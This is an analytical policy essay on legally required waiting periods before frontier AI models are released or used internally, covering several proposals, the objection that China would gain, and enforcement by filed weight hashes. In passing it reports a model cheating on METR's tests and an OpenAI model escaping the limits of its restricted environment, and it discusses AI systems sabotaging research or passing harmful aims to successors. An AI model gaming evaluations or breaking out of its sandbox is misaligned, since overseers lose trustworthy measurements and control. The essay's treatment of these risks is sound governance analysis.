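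Early access for maintainers of widely used software would reduce this drawback without ending the wait for everyone else. It would not help the small company unless the exemption were so wide that it amounted to a public release. A wait would also delay fixes for an older model's known weaknesses if those fixes came in a new model, so a drafter would probably want to exempt releases that only strengthen safeguards. Newer models are not always safer, however. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests more than its predecessors did, so for a model like that, keeping the old version for a few more weeks might not reduce security.

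## Whether the wait should also cover use inside the lab

A waiting period that covers only public release lets the lab use its finished model from the first day. Engineers could have it write software, run experiments and help build its successor while customers kept using the old model. Such a wait would not slow the arrival of more powerful models, so critics worry that it would mainly hide from the public what labs already have.

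### The gap between internal and public models

According to Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, the companies that build the most advanced future systems will be the first to use them. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) adds that before any customer sees a model, staff could misuse it or it could act against its developer's intentions. Even storing the weights could be an unacceptable risk if thieves could get at them. OpenAI has ranked its own risks in a similar way, writing in August 2026 that it had focused its monitoring on the internal use and training of frontier models because it considered them its highest-risk work. These are judgements, and nobody has measured how much of the harm would come from internal use.

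Even without a legal wait, a lab can use a model internally for months before public release. Anthropic began using the first version of Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The public first got a comparable model, Fable 5, on 9 June, 105 days later. If Anthropic had filed Mythos on the day it began using it, a 45-day wait would have ended on 10 April and would not have delayed public access.

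The post's main argument concerns models that do AI research. A lab might use a model internally to build a more capable successor, then release the successor. If the first model had acquired harmful aims, it could have passed them on. A check just before release would then come late, and the successor might be capable enough to appear safe. The post also argues that public release shows people what current AI can do, keeps one company from having sole access to it, and gives outside safety researchers better models to study. It therefore recommends delaying release only if development and internal use slow down as well.

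The post concedes that a delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. Releasing a model also lets rivals use it in their own research or train on its outputs, which the post calls plausibly the biggest drawback of release. Its conclusion is tentative, and it says a wait on release might be a useful step towards a wait on internal use. The case against a wait that covers only release is strongest if AI systems do much of a lab's research, because the lab then gains more from using the model early.

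### Greenblatt's objection to release deadlines

In *Attaching requirements to model releases has serious downsides*, a post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt objects to making labs meet safety requirements before each launch. He writes mainly about disclosure requirements but says the same question arises for other requirements.

Labs are already in a hurry to launch, he argues, so staff would rush any task that delayed a launch, and safety researchers would drop more useful work to finish it. A fixed wait partly avoids this, because finishing a report early would not bring the launch forward. But if the lab had to complete the report before the wait could start, staff would again have a reason to rush.

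Greenblatt also thinks most of the risk probably comes from internal use. By launch day, staff have very likely been using the model, and someone could already have stolen it. Rules tied to release may lead people to think a model is harmless until launch, and he worries that even people who know better will act as if that were true. Such rules are also poorly suited to models that a lab never releases, which would matter a lot if a lab's internal models were more than a year ahead of its public ones.

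He would prefer labs to disclose information every three months, or within about a month of a launch. The reports could also cover unreleased models that are clearly more capable than the public ones and that staff have used for longer than a set period. California's regular summaries of the risks from internal use already work similarly.

However, Greenblatt also opposes requiring disclosure before internal use. He expects that this would worsen the rush, complicate the rules, and lead labs to resist revealing unannounced models. He would instead treat tests of one model as evidence about the next, and have labs keep safeguards strong enough for anything they might train in the following six months. He accepts that labs couldn't feasibly maintain this margin if progress became much faster. His alternative is therefore weakest when AI doing AI research greatly speeds up progress, which is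 the situation a wait on internal use is meant to address.

### Anna Wang's proposal

On 11 November 2026 Anna Wang proposed a waiting period for internal use itself. It would apply to each checkpoint of a model and would work as follows:

1. The lab computes a checkpoint's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and files it with an auditor.
2. The lab may use that checkpoint for safety testing but for no other internal work.
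3. After a set number of days, the lab may use the checkpoint in its ordinary work. The wait would start at 10 days and might later rise to 90.

Wang would allow further training during the wait. Training changes the weights and therefore the hash, so the new checkpoint would need its own filing and wait. With a 10-day wait, a lab that filed one checkpoint on 1 March and an improved one on 8 March could use the first from 11 March and the second from 18 March. A ban on further training would make the rule close to a pause, leaving expensive chips idle after each filing. It would also discourage labs from filing early.

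Because filing takes almost no effort, a lab would probably file every checkpoint it might want to use. In practice, its staff would always work with a version at least 10 days old. The lab would have no reason to file an unfinished model instead of a finished one, as it might under a wait on release, because it could file both. But it could not test every version thoroughly, and 10 days is well short of the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice.

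The exemption for training leaves some risk in place. OpenAI counted frontier training runs, as well as internal use, among its most dangerous work. Labs also use finished models to grade the answers of models in training, and a drafter would have to say whether a checkpoint that does this counts as in training or in internal use. Safety testing is also hard to separate from internal use, since one way to test a model for dangerous skills is to give it real research tasks, and a lab could keep the results and call the work a test.

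A rule on internal use also needs a clear test for which models it covers, because outsiders never see many of the models a lab trains. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait covers only models that advance the frontier, and the company decides which ones do. A threshold based on training computation would leave less to the company's judgement, but it would also cover large, unremarkable models.

Wang's proposal includes an exception for emergencies. A lab might, for example, need its newest model to repair a flaw that attackers were already exploiting. If the lab alone could declare an emergency, competitive pressure would soon lead it to stretch the definition. A drafter could limit this by requiring the lab to tell the auditor at once, record what the model did, and stop using it when the emergency ended.

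### AI research with older models

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, proposes a much longer wait that would cover only AI research. Labs could use a model to conduct or assist AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Nine months is the group's best guess, and the group drew up all the paper's proposals in about a week.

Suppose a law made a lab wait nine months before its researchers could use a new model, but only 45 days before releasing it to the public. If the lab finished models on 1 January, 1 May and 1 September, its researchers could start using the January model on 1 October. Customers would have had the May model since mid-June and would get the September one in mid-October, putting them one or two models ahead of the researchers. The AI Futures Project calls this a "negative internal-public gap" and thinks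 it would help society respond to new abilities before labs built on them. The internal wait would also postpone the day when an AI system could sabotage research or give its own aims to the next model.

The law would have to cover work done outside the lab. Otherwise a lab could pay another company to do the research with a newer public model. For a related proposal, the group suggests that labs agree not to buy AI-generated data from outsiders or train on customers' data.

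A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post objected that it would be hard to say when training ends. Labs keep adjusting models after the main training run, and a lab would want the earliest possible date. Wang's rule largely avoids this problem because the wait starts when the lab files a particular checkpoint, whether or not training is over.

The AI Futures Project thinks a good rule based on risk would be better than a fixed delay. Outside assessors would estimate the danger at each lab, and the lab could continue as long as the estimate stayed below a limit. Labs would then have a reason to choose safer designs or withdraw a misbehaving model, whereas neither step would shorten a fixed wait. But the group admits that governments could abuse such assessments more easily than a fixed delay to punish a company they disliked. It also expects labs to press the assessors for favourable findings.

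### How much an internal wait would slow the next model

Unlike a wait on release, a wait on internal use can slow work on the next model, because researchers have to keep using a weaker AI assistant. Each new model is delayed by less than the length of the wait, though, because the researchers keep working.

Suppose the next model would take 100 days of work if researchers used the old model throughout, and that the newest model makes them s times as fast. If a waiting period means they must use the old model for the first W days, they finish after W + (100 − W)/s days. That is W × (1 − 1/s) days later than if they had used the newest model from the first day.

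| How much faster the newest model makes the work | No internal wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 91 days | 92 days | 96 days | 99 days |
| 1.25 times | 80 days | 83 days | 92 days | 98 days |
| 2 times | 50 days | 57 days | 80 days | 95 days |
| 5 times | 20 days | 31 days | 68 days | 92 days |

A 90-day wait before a lab can use its newest model hardly matters if the model adds little. But if the model makes research five times as fast, a project that would take 20 days with it takes 92 days with the wait. This example probably overstates the delay, because part of the work is a long training run on fixed hardware, which a better assistant can't shorten much. The AI Futures Project also says the effect of its nine-month rule depends on how much the model speeds up research. It suggests that people who doubt AI will rapidly improve itself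 might accept the rule, because they would expect it to have little effect.

Critics of short waits have focused on the total delay. Anthropic's 14-day wait could grow over time, The Straits Times reports. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls 14 days far too little. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI starts to improve itself. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, but if each new model doubled the speed of research, the actual delay would be about 42 days.

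Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Anthropic has decided to postpone the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, which would delay progress by about as much in one step. On the same assumptions, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would add six to nine months over six generations. According to Common Dreams, he also proposes compulsory risk assessments before training or internal use. These could stop a dangerous model earlier than a wait could, if someone had the power to act on them.

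### The costs of an internal wait

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Code is only a rough measure of research progress. A wait would not undo that gain, because engineers would lose only the newest model's improvement, as customers would during a wait on release. If the newest model saved each of 2,000 employees an hour each working day, the company would lose about 14,000 hours during a ten-day wait on all internal work and about 128,000 during a 90-day wait. Wang's rule would impose this loss on the whole company, including people who don't build AI, while Amodei's version would mostly affect researchers.

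Making the wait cover internal use would also hinder safety work. Wang's rule would let staff test a new model, but they might also want to use it to study other models or to search for attacks on the lab's network. The lab would have to use older models to monitor a model still in training, and these may miss things a stronger model would detect. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if labs abused them.

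It would be harder to check compliance with a wait on internal use than with a wait on release, because a release is public, while only someone with access to the lab's systems can see who is using a model internally. If the wait covered only AI research, an auditor would also have to decide what counts as research. For example, a model might repair a program that the lab uses both to serve customers and to train its next model. A ban on all internal work, like Wang's, would make that question easier but would burden the lab more.

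Ordinary internal use also reveals flaws. OpenAI has disclosed that it paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after the model got around the limits of its restricted environment, and that it restored access weeks later. Staff found the problem while they could still switch the model off. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post worried that the nine-month rule would let capabilities build up without real-world evidence about whether models behave as intended. Customers would supply some of that evidence under the rule, but they would also be exposed to the flaws.

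If a lab had to wait as long to use a model internally as to release it, staff and customers would start using it on the same day, and formal tests would provide the only evidence before launch. Lawmakers could avoid this by setting separate dates. For example, staff might use the model for ordinary work once basic safety tests were done, customers might get it on day 45, and researchers might use it to build its successor from day 60. The lab would then have several weeks of experience with the model before launch, and the public would still get it before the lab's researchers could build on it. However, staff could misuse the model during those weeks, and auditors would have to separate ordinary work from research.

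## The objection that foreign developers would gain

An American law can make every American lab wait before launching a model, but it may not apply to a lab in Beijing, which could gain ground in the meantime. The most prominent person to make this argument is David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. He said in June 2026 that "an FDA for AI", modelled on the agency that approves medicines, could make the United States lose its lead, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. He put that lead at only six to nine months and said that "every month counts".

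Sacks returned to the subject on 17 July, a day after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, which is programming what users see on a screen, and cost roughly 40 percent less. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), Sacks wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" while the rest of the world "won't play by our rules". He was attacking bans on new data centres and proposals for federal approval of new models, but his reasoning also applies to a fixed wait. If the law kept a finished American model off the market for 45 days, Moonshot would have that much longer to catch up and win customers.

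Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants the labs to slow down, but he accepts part of this argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead if they slowed any more than that (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*).

The objection assumes that Chinese labs would escape the rule, that they are close enough behind for a delay of a few weeks to matter, that customers would move to their models, and that this would make the world less safe or the United States weaker. If any of these assumptions is false, the objection loses most of its force.

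### Which labs the rule would reach

If a waiting period applied only to labs based in the United States, Moonshot could open its service to American customers on the day it finished a model, while OpenAI waited. Both would have to wait if the law covered anyone who sells a frontier model in the United States. Lawmakers often choose this broader version. The EU's AI Act covers foreign companies that offer their models in Europe, and Hassabis wants his standards body to cover models from every country. Warner's July bill would apply when a company introduces a model into "interstate or foreign commerce", which would probably include a Chinese company selling to Americans through its website. The reference to foreign commerce should also stop an American lab from launching in London while it waits at home.

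A rule on sellers works because they need customers in the country, but a lab can publish its weights without selling anything. Moonshot opened its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights on 27 July. An American rule on sellers could have delayed Americans' access to the service, but it could not have kept the weights off a server abroad. Anyone who downloaded them could then run the model without dealing with Moonshot again. Axios points out that American regulators have no direct control over such a release.

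Congress could extend the wait to American companies that host foreign models for others. This would matter because Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* predicts that other companies will host Kimi K3 alongside Moonshot. Many small businesses would use the model through these hosts instead of buying the hardware. But the rule would miss companies that ran the model on their own machines, and regulators might not know who they were. A report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already in wide use across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track.

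The government also has blunter tools, including sanctions and the Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies. Thorbecke reports in *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for 'Open' AI* that after Kimi K3 came out, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both were "on the table" in response to alleged copying of American models. These measures could hurt Moonshot's business, but they would not remove copies of Kimi K3 from people's computers.

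### What China requires before a launch

Chinese labs have their own rules to follow. Under China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company needs a security assessment and must register its algorithm if it offers the mainland public a service that could influence public opinion. Officials have 30 working days to register an algorithm once the paperwork is complete. Like the 30 days in the American AI Security Act, this is a deadline for officials rather than a minimum wait for the company. The process can take longer if officials are dissatisfied with the answers, so for public chatbots the system works more like licensing than a waiting period.

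The measures cover only services offered to the mainland public. A lab that only posts weights for download therefore has a good argument that they don't apply to it, although a company that used those weights for a public chatbot in China would have to register the chatbot. The checks are also mainly about political content. *China's Mythos Moment*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, says that the government does not seem to monitor new models for hacking or biological abilities, and that Moonshot released Kimi K3 seemingly without close scrutiny.

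China could become stricter about releasing models. The newsletter ChinaTalk cites a Reuters report of 7 July that Beijing was considering whether to bar the most powerful future models from public release or restrict them to domestic use. Four of the newsletter's contributors estimated what would happen when a Chinese lab built a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. None thought an unrestricted release was the most likely outcome. One saw a 65 percent chance that ministries and trusted companies would get the model first and the public much later. These are informed guesses, but if this contributor is right, the best Chinese models could reach the public after a longer delay than any American bill proposes.

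The objection's first premise, that foreign developers wouldn't have to wait, is largely true for now. A well-drafted law could make Chinese companies wait before selling to Americans, but it couldn't make them wait before publishing model weights, as Chinese labs do for many of their best models.

### How far behind the followers are

The effect of a wait depends on the follower lag, the time trailing developers take to match a capability the leaders have reached. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. The estimate covers open models from any country, though the best are now mostly Chinese. The lag is longer for hacking. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, was the best open model on its index of cyber capabilities and matched closed models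 from six to seven months earlier. CAISI tested another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April and judged it about eight months behind the US frontier overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

The simplest calculation subtracts the wait from the lag. It assumes that American models reach the public later by the full length of the wait and that nothing else changes.

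| Follower lag | American lead with no wait | 30-day wait | 45-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (open models, overall) | 122 days | 92 days | 77 days | 32 days |
| 6.5 months (open models, hacking) | 198 days | 168 days | 153 days | 108 days |
| 8 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall) | 243 days | 213 days | 198 days | 153 days |

None of these waits would put the average follower in front. But a 90-day wait would use up about three-quarters of a four-month lead, which makes Sacks's concern reasonable for the longest proposed wait. A 30-day wait would use up a quarter. The loss would happen only once, because a wait on release doesn't slow training. With a 45-day wait, the lead would shrink from 122 days to 77 and then stay there. Amodei's warning is about slower development, where the loss grows for as long as the slowdown lasts.

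The four-month figure may be too low. Epoch AI puts the average gap between open and closed models at eight points on its capabilities index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart. At the recent rate of about 14 points a year, eight points takes nearly seven months. The gap in months and the gap in points can differ because the top score rises in jumps, so an open model can be well below today's leader and still match one that led quite recently. A 90-day wait would remove about 3.5 of the eight points, less than half.

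Averages also hide large differences between tasks. In front-end coding, Kimi K3 was ahead of the American models on the day it came out, so Moonshot would have led there with or without an American waiting period. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports hacking tests that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart (CAISI) ran a week after the model's launch, and in these tests the best American models were ahead. In one test, each model had to break into a simulated company network in 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. In another, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models took full control of the program in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did. The institutes tested the American models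 with some of their safeguards switched off, so the results compare underlying ability, not what a customer could get.

The lag may have begun to grow in late 2026. A US rule that took effect on 19 November makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai has missed its November target for its next flagship model. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Both claims come from unnamed people. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports an estimate that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind.

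### Followers that learn from American releases

The subtraction assumes that Chinese labs would advance just as fast if American models came out later, but they may not, because they learn from those models. The best-known method is distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. An expert interviewed by the Council on Foreign Relations says that distillation lets a company avoid much of the expense of training, and that Moonshot's Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Moonshot. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's design.

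ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates how much this learning is worth. It starts from an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that advantage alone should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months. Using evidence such as DeepSeek's published distillation experiments, the institute estimates that distillation recovers about half of that lead, or six and a half months. That fits Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk adds other advantages of being second, such as buying older training data cheaply and copying techniques that American labs have already shown to work. It concludes that Chinese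 labs would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans so closely.

If Chinese labs learn from American releases, making American labs wait also delays the Chinese labs. Suppose each day of American delay delays the Chinese labs by p days, where p is between 0 and 1. With a lag of L days and a wait of W days, the American lead in public models becomes L − W × (1 − p). If p is 0, the lead shrinks by the full wait, to L − W. If p is 1, the Chinese labs launch later by the full wait and the lead doesn't change. The results for a four-month lag are as follows.

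| Share of the delay passed on | 30-day wait | 45-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 days | 77 days | 32 days |
| Half | 107 days | 99 days | 77 days |
| All | 122 days | 122 days | 122 days |

This effect is limited, because a wait cannot set Chinese labs back by more than they gain from learning from American models. If that learning puts them six months ahead of where they would otherwise be, the United States would lose much of its lead in a year-long wait, even if the full delay passed through to Chinese labs at first. A 90-day wait is well within the limit. The American lead in what labs have built would even grow, because American labs would keep training at the same speed while Chinese labs learned from older models. ChinaTalk therefore concludes that delaying releases would probably preserve the real American lead and might widen it.

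The AI Futures Project applies the same reasoning to a much harsher measure, a halt to the development of better models in the United States. It puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up after a halt, because so much Chinese progress depends on American models and methods. A waiting period doesn't stop development, so it should reduce the American lead far less. The group adds that Washington could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. Speeding up would be easy under a waiting period, since Congress could let the authority shorten the wait and labs could release models they had already finished.

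Nobody has measured p. Chinese labs also gain from smuggled chips, researchers who change jobs, gossip about new techniques and stolen secrets or weights, and a wait would delay none of these. Theft could become more valuable, because a thief who stole the weights on the filing date would have the model 45 days before any customer. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to keep out a major state's intelligence services.

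American labs are also making distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures cut the data harvested by 90 to 99 percent, though the company expects attackers to find ways around them. Coding is harder to protect because a programming assistant has to send its actions to the customer's computer, and Chinese labs can train on those actions.

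Success against distillation would lower p, since labs that can't copy new American models lose little when those models come late. But it would also lengthen the lag, because copying helps Chinese labs stay close. A wait therefore threatens the American lead most if Chinese labs are only a few months behind through their own work. For that reason, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what China can build from its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States. Moonshot's account of Kimi K3 would support Sacks, while the delays at Z.ai and Moonshot, which The Business Times attributes partly to better safeguards against distillation, support the other side.

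### Customers who might leave

The June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could have tested the third premise, since Anthropic's customers lost its best models for 18 days without warning, but nobody appears to have published figures on where those customers went or whether they came back. Even good figures would need careful reading, because the directive applied to only one lab and its customers could move to OpenAI or Google. A waiting period for all labs would remove that option, but it would also leave every existing model in service.

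The evidence on Chinese models in general suggests that customers choose them mainly for their price. AI Proem's newsletter article *Virtual Fireside* says that by July seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese open-weight models, and calls this "a price story, not a capability story". OpenRouter gives software developers access to many companies' models, so its users can switch models much more easily than, say, a bank that has spent a year connecting one model to its systems. The House committee found that cost, the freedom to customise and near-frontier performance were driving adoption across the economy. These customers were choosing Chinese models before any waiting period existed.

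A waiting period could still persuade some of the others to choose foreign models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) argues that many companies would prefer a model like Kimi K3, which is nearly as good as the best, costs 40 percent less and runs on their own computers. A waiting period would delay stronger domestic models, so foreign models would more often be nearly as good as the best ones available.

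Suppose an American lab finishes a model on 1 November and a better one on 1 March, the same day a Chinese lab releases a cheaper model that matches the November one. Without a waiting period, the American lab could release its better model that day. A 45-day wait would delay it until 15 April, and until then the best American model on sale would be no better than the Chinese one. Customers who can switch in an afternoon might use the Chinese model for those six weeks, but those who need six months to change suppliers would probably wait for the new American model, particularly because the law would make its earliest launch date predictable.

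This example assumes the least favourable case, in which the Chinese lab gains nothing from American releases. If the wait delayed the Chinese model by the same amount, that model would also arrive on 15 April, and customers would have the same choice as without a wait.

The lost sales would not all go to China, either. ChinaTalk expects delays to cost American labs revenue but doubts that Chinese labs would gain it. The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. When Chinese labs publish a model's weights, other firms, including American ones, can also earn money from hosting it. Chinese labs could still gain influence, since a model can spread widely without earning its developer much.

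### Safety and national strength

Customers who ran a published Chinese model themselves would avoid the monitoring that comes with a hosted one. In tests by the British and American institutes, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or carry out attacks. It completed the whole simulated break-in in one of ten attempts, so it can sometimes attack a small, badly defended company without help once someone has given it a way in. The House committee adds that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect.

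But the most dangerous users, such as criminals, could download an unmonitored model like Kimi K3 whether or not American labs were waiting. Good open models do limit what a wait can achieve, because its security benefit lasts only until someone publishes an open model with the same ability. According to Epoch AI's figures for hacking, that takes six to seven months, so a 45-day wait would still leave defenders time to repair software before attackers had an equally good open model.

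A wait would have little effect on military strength. American labs could keep using their new models internally, and under Warner's bills the NSA would get access to each one weeks before the public. The larger effect would be commercial. The chairmen who introduced the House report compare Chinese AI with Huawei and ZTE telephone equipment, which small American carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked, even after Congress's intelligence committee warned about it in 2012. Removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars. The comparison is a fair warning about dependence, but the report found that the United States lacks an open-weight model that competes on price and performance, and a waiting period did not cause that.

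A badly drafted waiting period could worsen the shortage by delaying American open models that are no more capable than Chinese ones already available for download. Delaying such a model protects nobody, because anyone who wants its abilities can get them elsewhere. The rule could exempt models that score below the best published ones on tests of dangerous capabilities, but someone would have to run the comparison.

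In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, disputes the assumption behind this objection, that a country makes itself safer by removing rules to stay ahead. He argues that this belief rests on three promises: a lasting lead, faster innovation and greater security. On the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. He argues that it makes no sense to give up safety permanently for an advantage that disappears within months.

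This argument can be used both for and against a waiting period. A wait uses up a larger share of a short lead, as the subtraction shows, but that share is worth less if rivals soon catch up anyway. Abiri's figures end in early 2025, and the later estimates suggest that the American lead has lasted, at between four and eight months, even though each individual advantage is temporary. His evidence that rules can help innovation is weaker, because much of the research he cites concerns environmental regulation. His article is also about deregulation in general and doesn't examine a fixed delay.

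A supporter of Sacks could reply that a few months will matter enormously once AI systems can do most AI research, because a small lead could then grow quickly. This is a serious argument against slowing research but a weak one against delaying public release, since American labs could use their newest models for research throughout the wait. The argument is much stronger against the rules on internal use that Wang and the AI Futures Project propose.

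Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and industry critic, replies to Sacks in *An open letter to David Sacks* that China is closing the gap, but not because the United States has too much AI regulation. The timing of Kimi K3's release gives his claim some support. When Moonshot released the model, no federal law delayed American launches, and the two interventions in June had held models back for only two or three weeks.

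The objection is also hard to settle because its holders rarely say how large a lead would be enough. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States had to be before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer. She thinks fear of China now rests on things that benchmarks can't disprove, such as its supply of electricity and engineers, but she finds that these would matter little during a slowdown. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American ones in 2025, and cheap electricity can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks. Critics of a waiting period could make their case easier to test by saying how large a lead they would need before accepting one.

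### Waits agreed between countries

If China imposed the same wait on its own labs, the first premise would fail. The effect on the American lead would depend on how much Chinese labs learn from American releases. If they learned nothing, both sides would launch 45 days later and the lead would stay at 122 days. If the American delay set Chinese labs back by the full 45 days, their own wait would add another 45, and the lead would grow to 167 days. China would therefore have a reason to refuse an equal wait, or to ask for something in return, such as easier access to chips. A shorter wait for followers would be fairer to China, but harder for an American senator to defend.

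A waiting period shared only with Britain and the EU would be easier to arrange, and it would stop labs from launching first in whichever of those places had no rule, but it would not bind the Chinese labs that Sacks is worried about.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States acting alone could slow development for at most a year or so, but that an agreement with China could slow it for years or even decades. It warns that such an agreement would need much stronger checks, because a government can hide computing power in ways a company cannot. Compliance with a waiting period before release would be easier to check. Both governments could see when a model was released, and each could give the other a hash of every model on its filing date without handing over the model. They would still have to agree on which models to cover, and neither could easily tell whether the other's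 security services had secretly used a model during the wait.

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but not about release dates, at least in public. ChinaTalk reports that AI guardrails came up when Trump and Xi Jinping met in May 2026, and that a Chinese vice minister said in June that China would explore cooperation on AI oversight. After another summit in September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on advanced AI. The channel could help if a model from one country attacked computers in the other, but it would not delay the release of models in either country.

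## How a waiting period would be enforced

Checking whether a lab has waited long enough is simple, but an enforcer would also have to decide which models must wait, whether the model a lab launches is the one it filed, and what counts as launching. Suppose a lab called Larch files a model, Larch 4, on 1 March under a law with a 45-day wait. It may launch the model on 15 April.

### Which models must wait

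Larch used 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the model on text and another 4 × 10²⁵ to shape its behaviour. Whether the model passes the usual threshold of 10²⁶ depends on which stages of training the law counts. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Obernolte and Trahan bill, counts both stages and any later fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. On that count the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, and Larch must wait. Under a law that counted only the first stage, the model would fall below the threshold and Larch would not have to wait.

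Computation is fairly easy to check against a lab's chip records and cloud bills, but it is an imperfect measure of what a model can do. A rival that trained a smaller model on Larch's answers might match Larch 4 at many tasks with a quarter of the computation, then launch at once. The threshold also goes out of date as labs learn to train equally capable models with less computation. The FRONTIER Act requires officials to review its threshold every two years and take efficiency into account, but only lets them raise it. Under the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update.

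A second test is based on the company's revenue and AI spending. The FRONTIER Act puts extra duties on developers that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The heaviest duties start at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Accountants can check these figures, but because a company must meet both thresholds, a start-up that had spent $3 billion and sold almost nothing would escape the extra duties, however dangerous its model. A rule based on company size alone would have the opposite flaw, delaying a small translation model because a large company had built it.

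A test based on measured capability would track the danger most closely, but it is the hardest to define. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a draft bill, describes one group of worrying capabilities as those that could "materially enable or accelerate offensive cyber operations". A legal dispute over "materially" could outlast the waiting period. A numerical score would be clearer, but scores can be very uncertain. METR's estimates of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted cheating, so the model could have fallen on either side of a 50-hour threshold. A lab could also test half-heartedly to stay below the threshold.

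| Coverage test | Dangerous models it misses | Harmless models it catches | When the lab knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Small models trained on a stronger model's answers | Large models with ordinary abilities | Before training |
| Revenue and spending | Models from well-funded labs with few sales | Small models from large companies | Before training |
| Measured capability | Models that testers examined badly | Models that do well on tests but not in real use | After training and testing |

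The capability test also requires the judgement that a fixed wait is meant to avoid, because someone must examine a model before anyone knows whether it has to wait. A workable law would probably cover models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and let the authority add a smaller model only if its scores on published tests matched those of models already covered. That would cover Larch's imitator, though perhaps only after its launch.

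### The filing and the hash

On 1 March Larch uses a public formula to compute the hash of the file containing its weights. One common type of hash is a string of 64 characters. Larch sends the hash to the authority, which records the date. The hash lets the authority identify one exact version of the weights without holding a copy, and nobody can work out the weights from it. Avoiding copies matters because a government store of every unreleased frontier model would attract thieves.

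On launch day an inspector repeats the calculation and compares the two strings. If Larch publishes its weights, anyone can run this check. If Larch sells the model as a hosted service, customers see only its answers, so the inspector needs access to the servers.

Labs often compress a model before serving it so that it runs on fewer chips. Compression changes the model's numbers and therefore its hash. Larch could also file the hash of each compressed version, or it could file the compression program, which the inspector could run on the original to see whether the result matches the model being served. Larch would need to keep the original file too, since an inspector can't investigate a mismatch without it.

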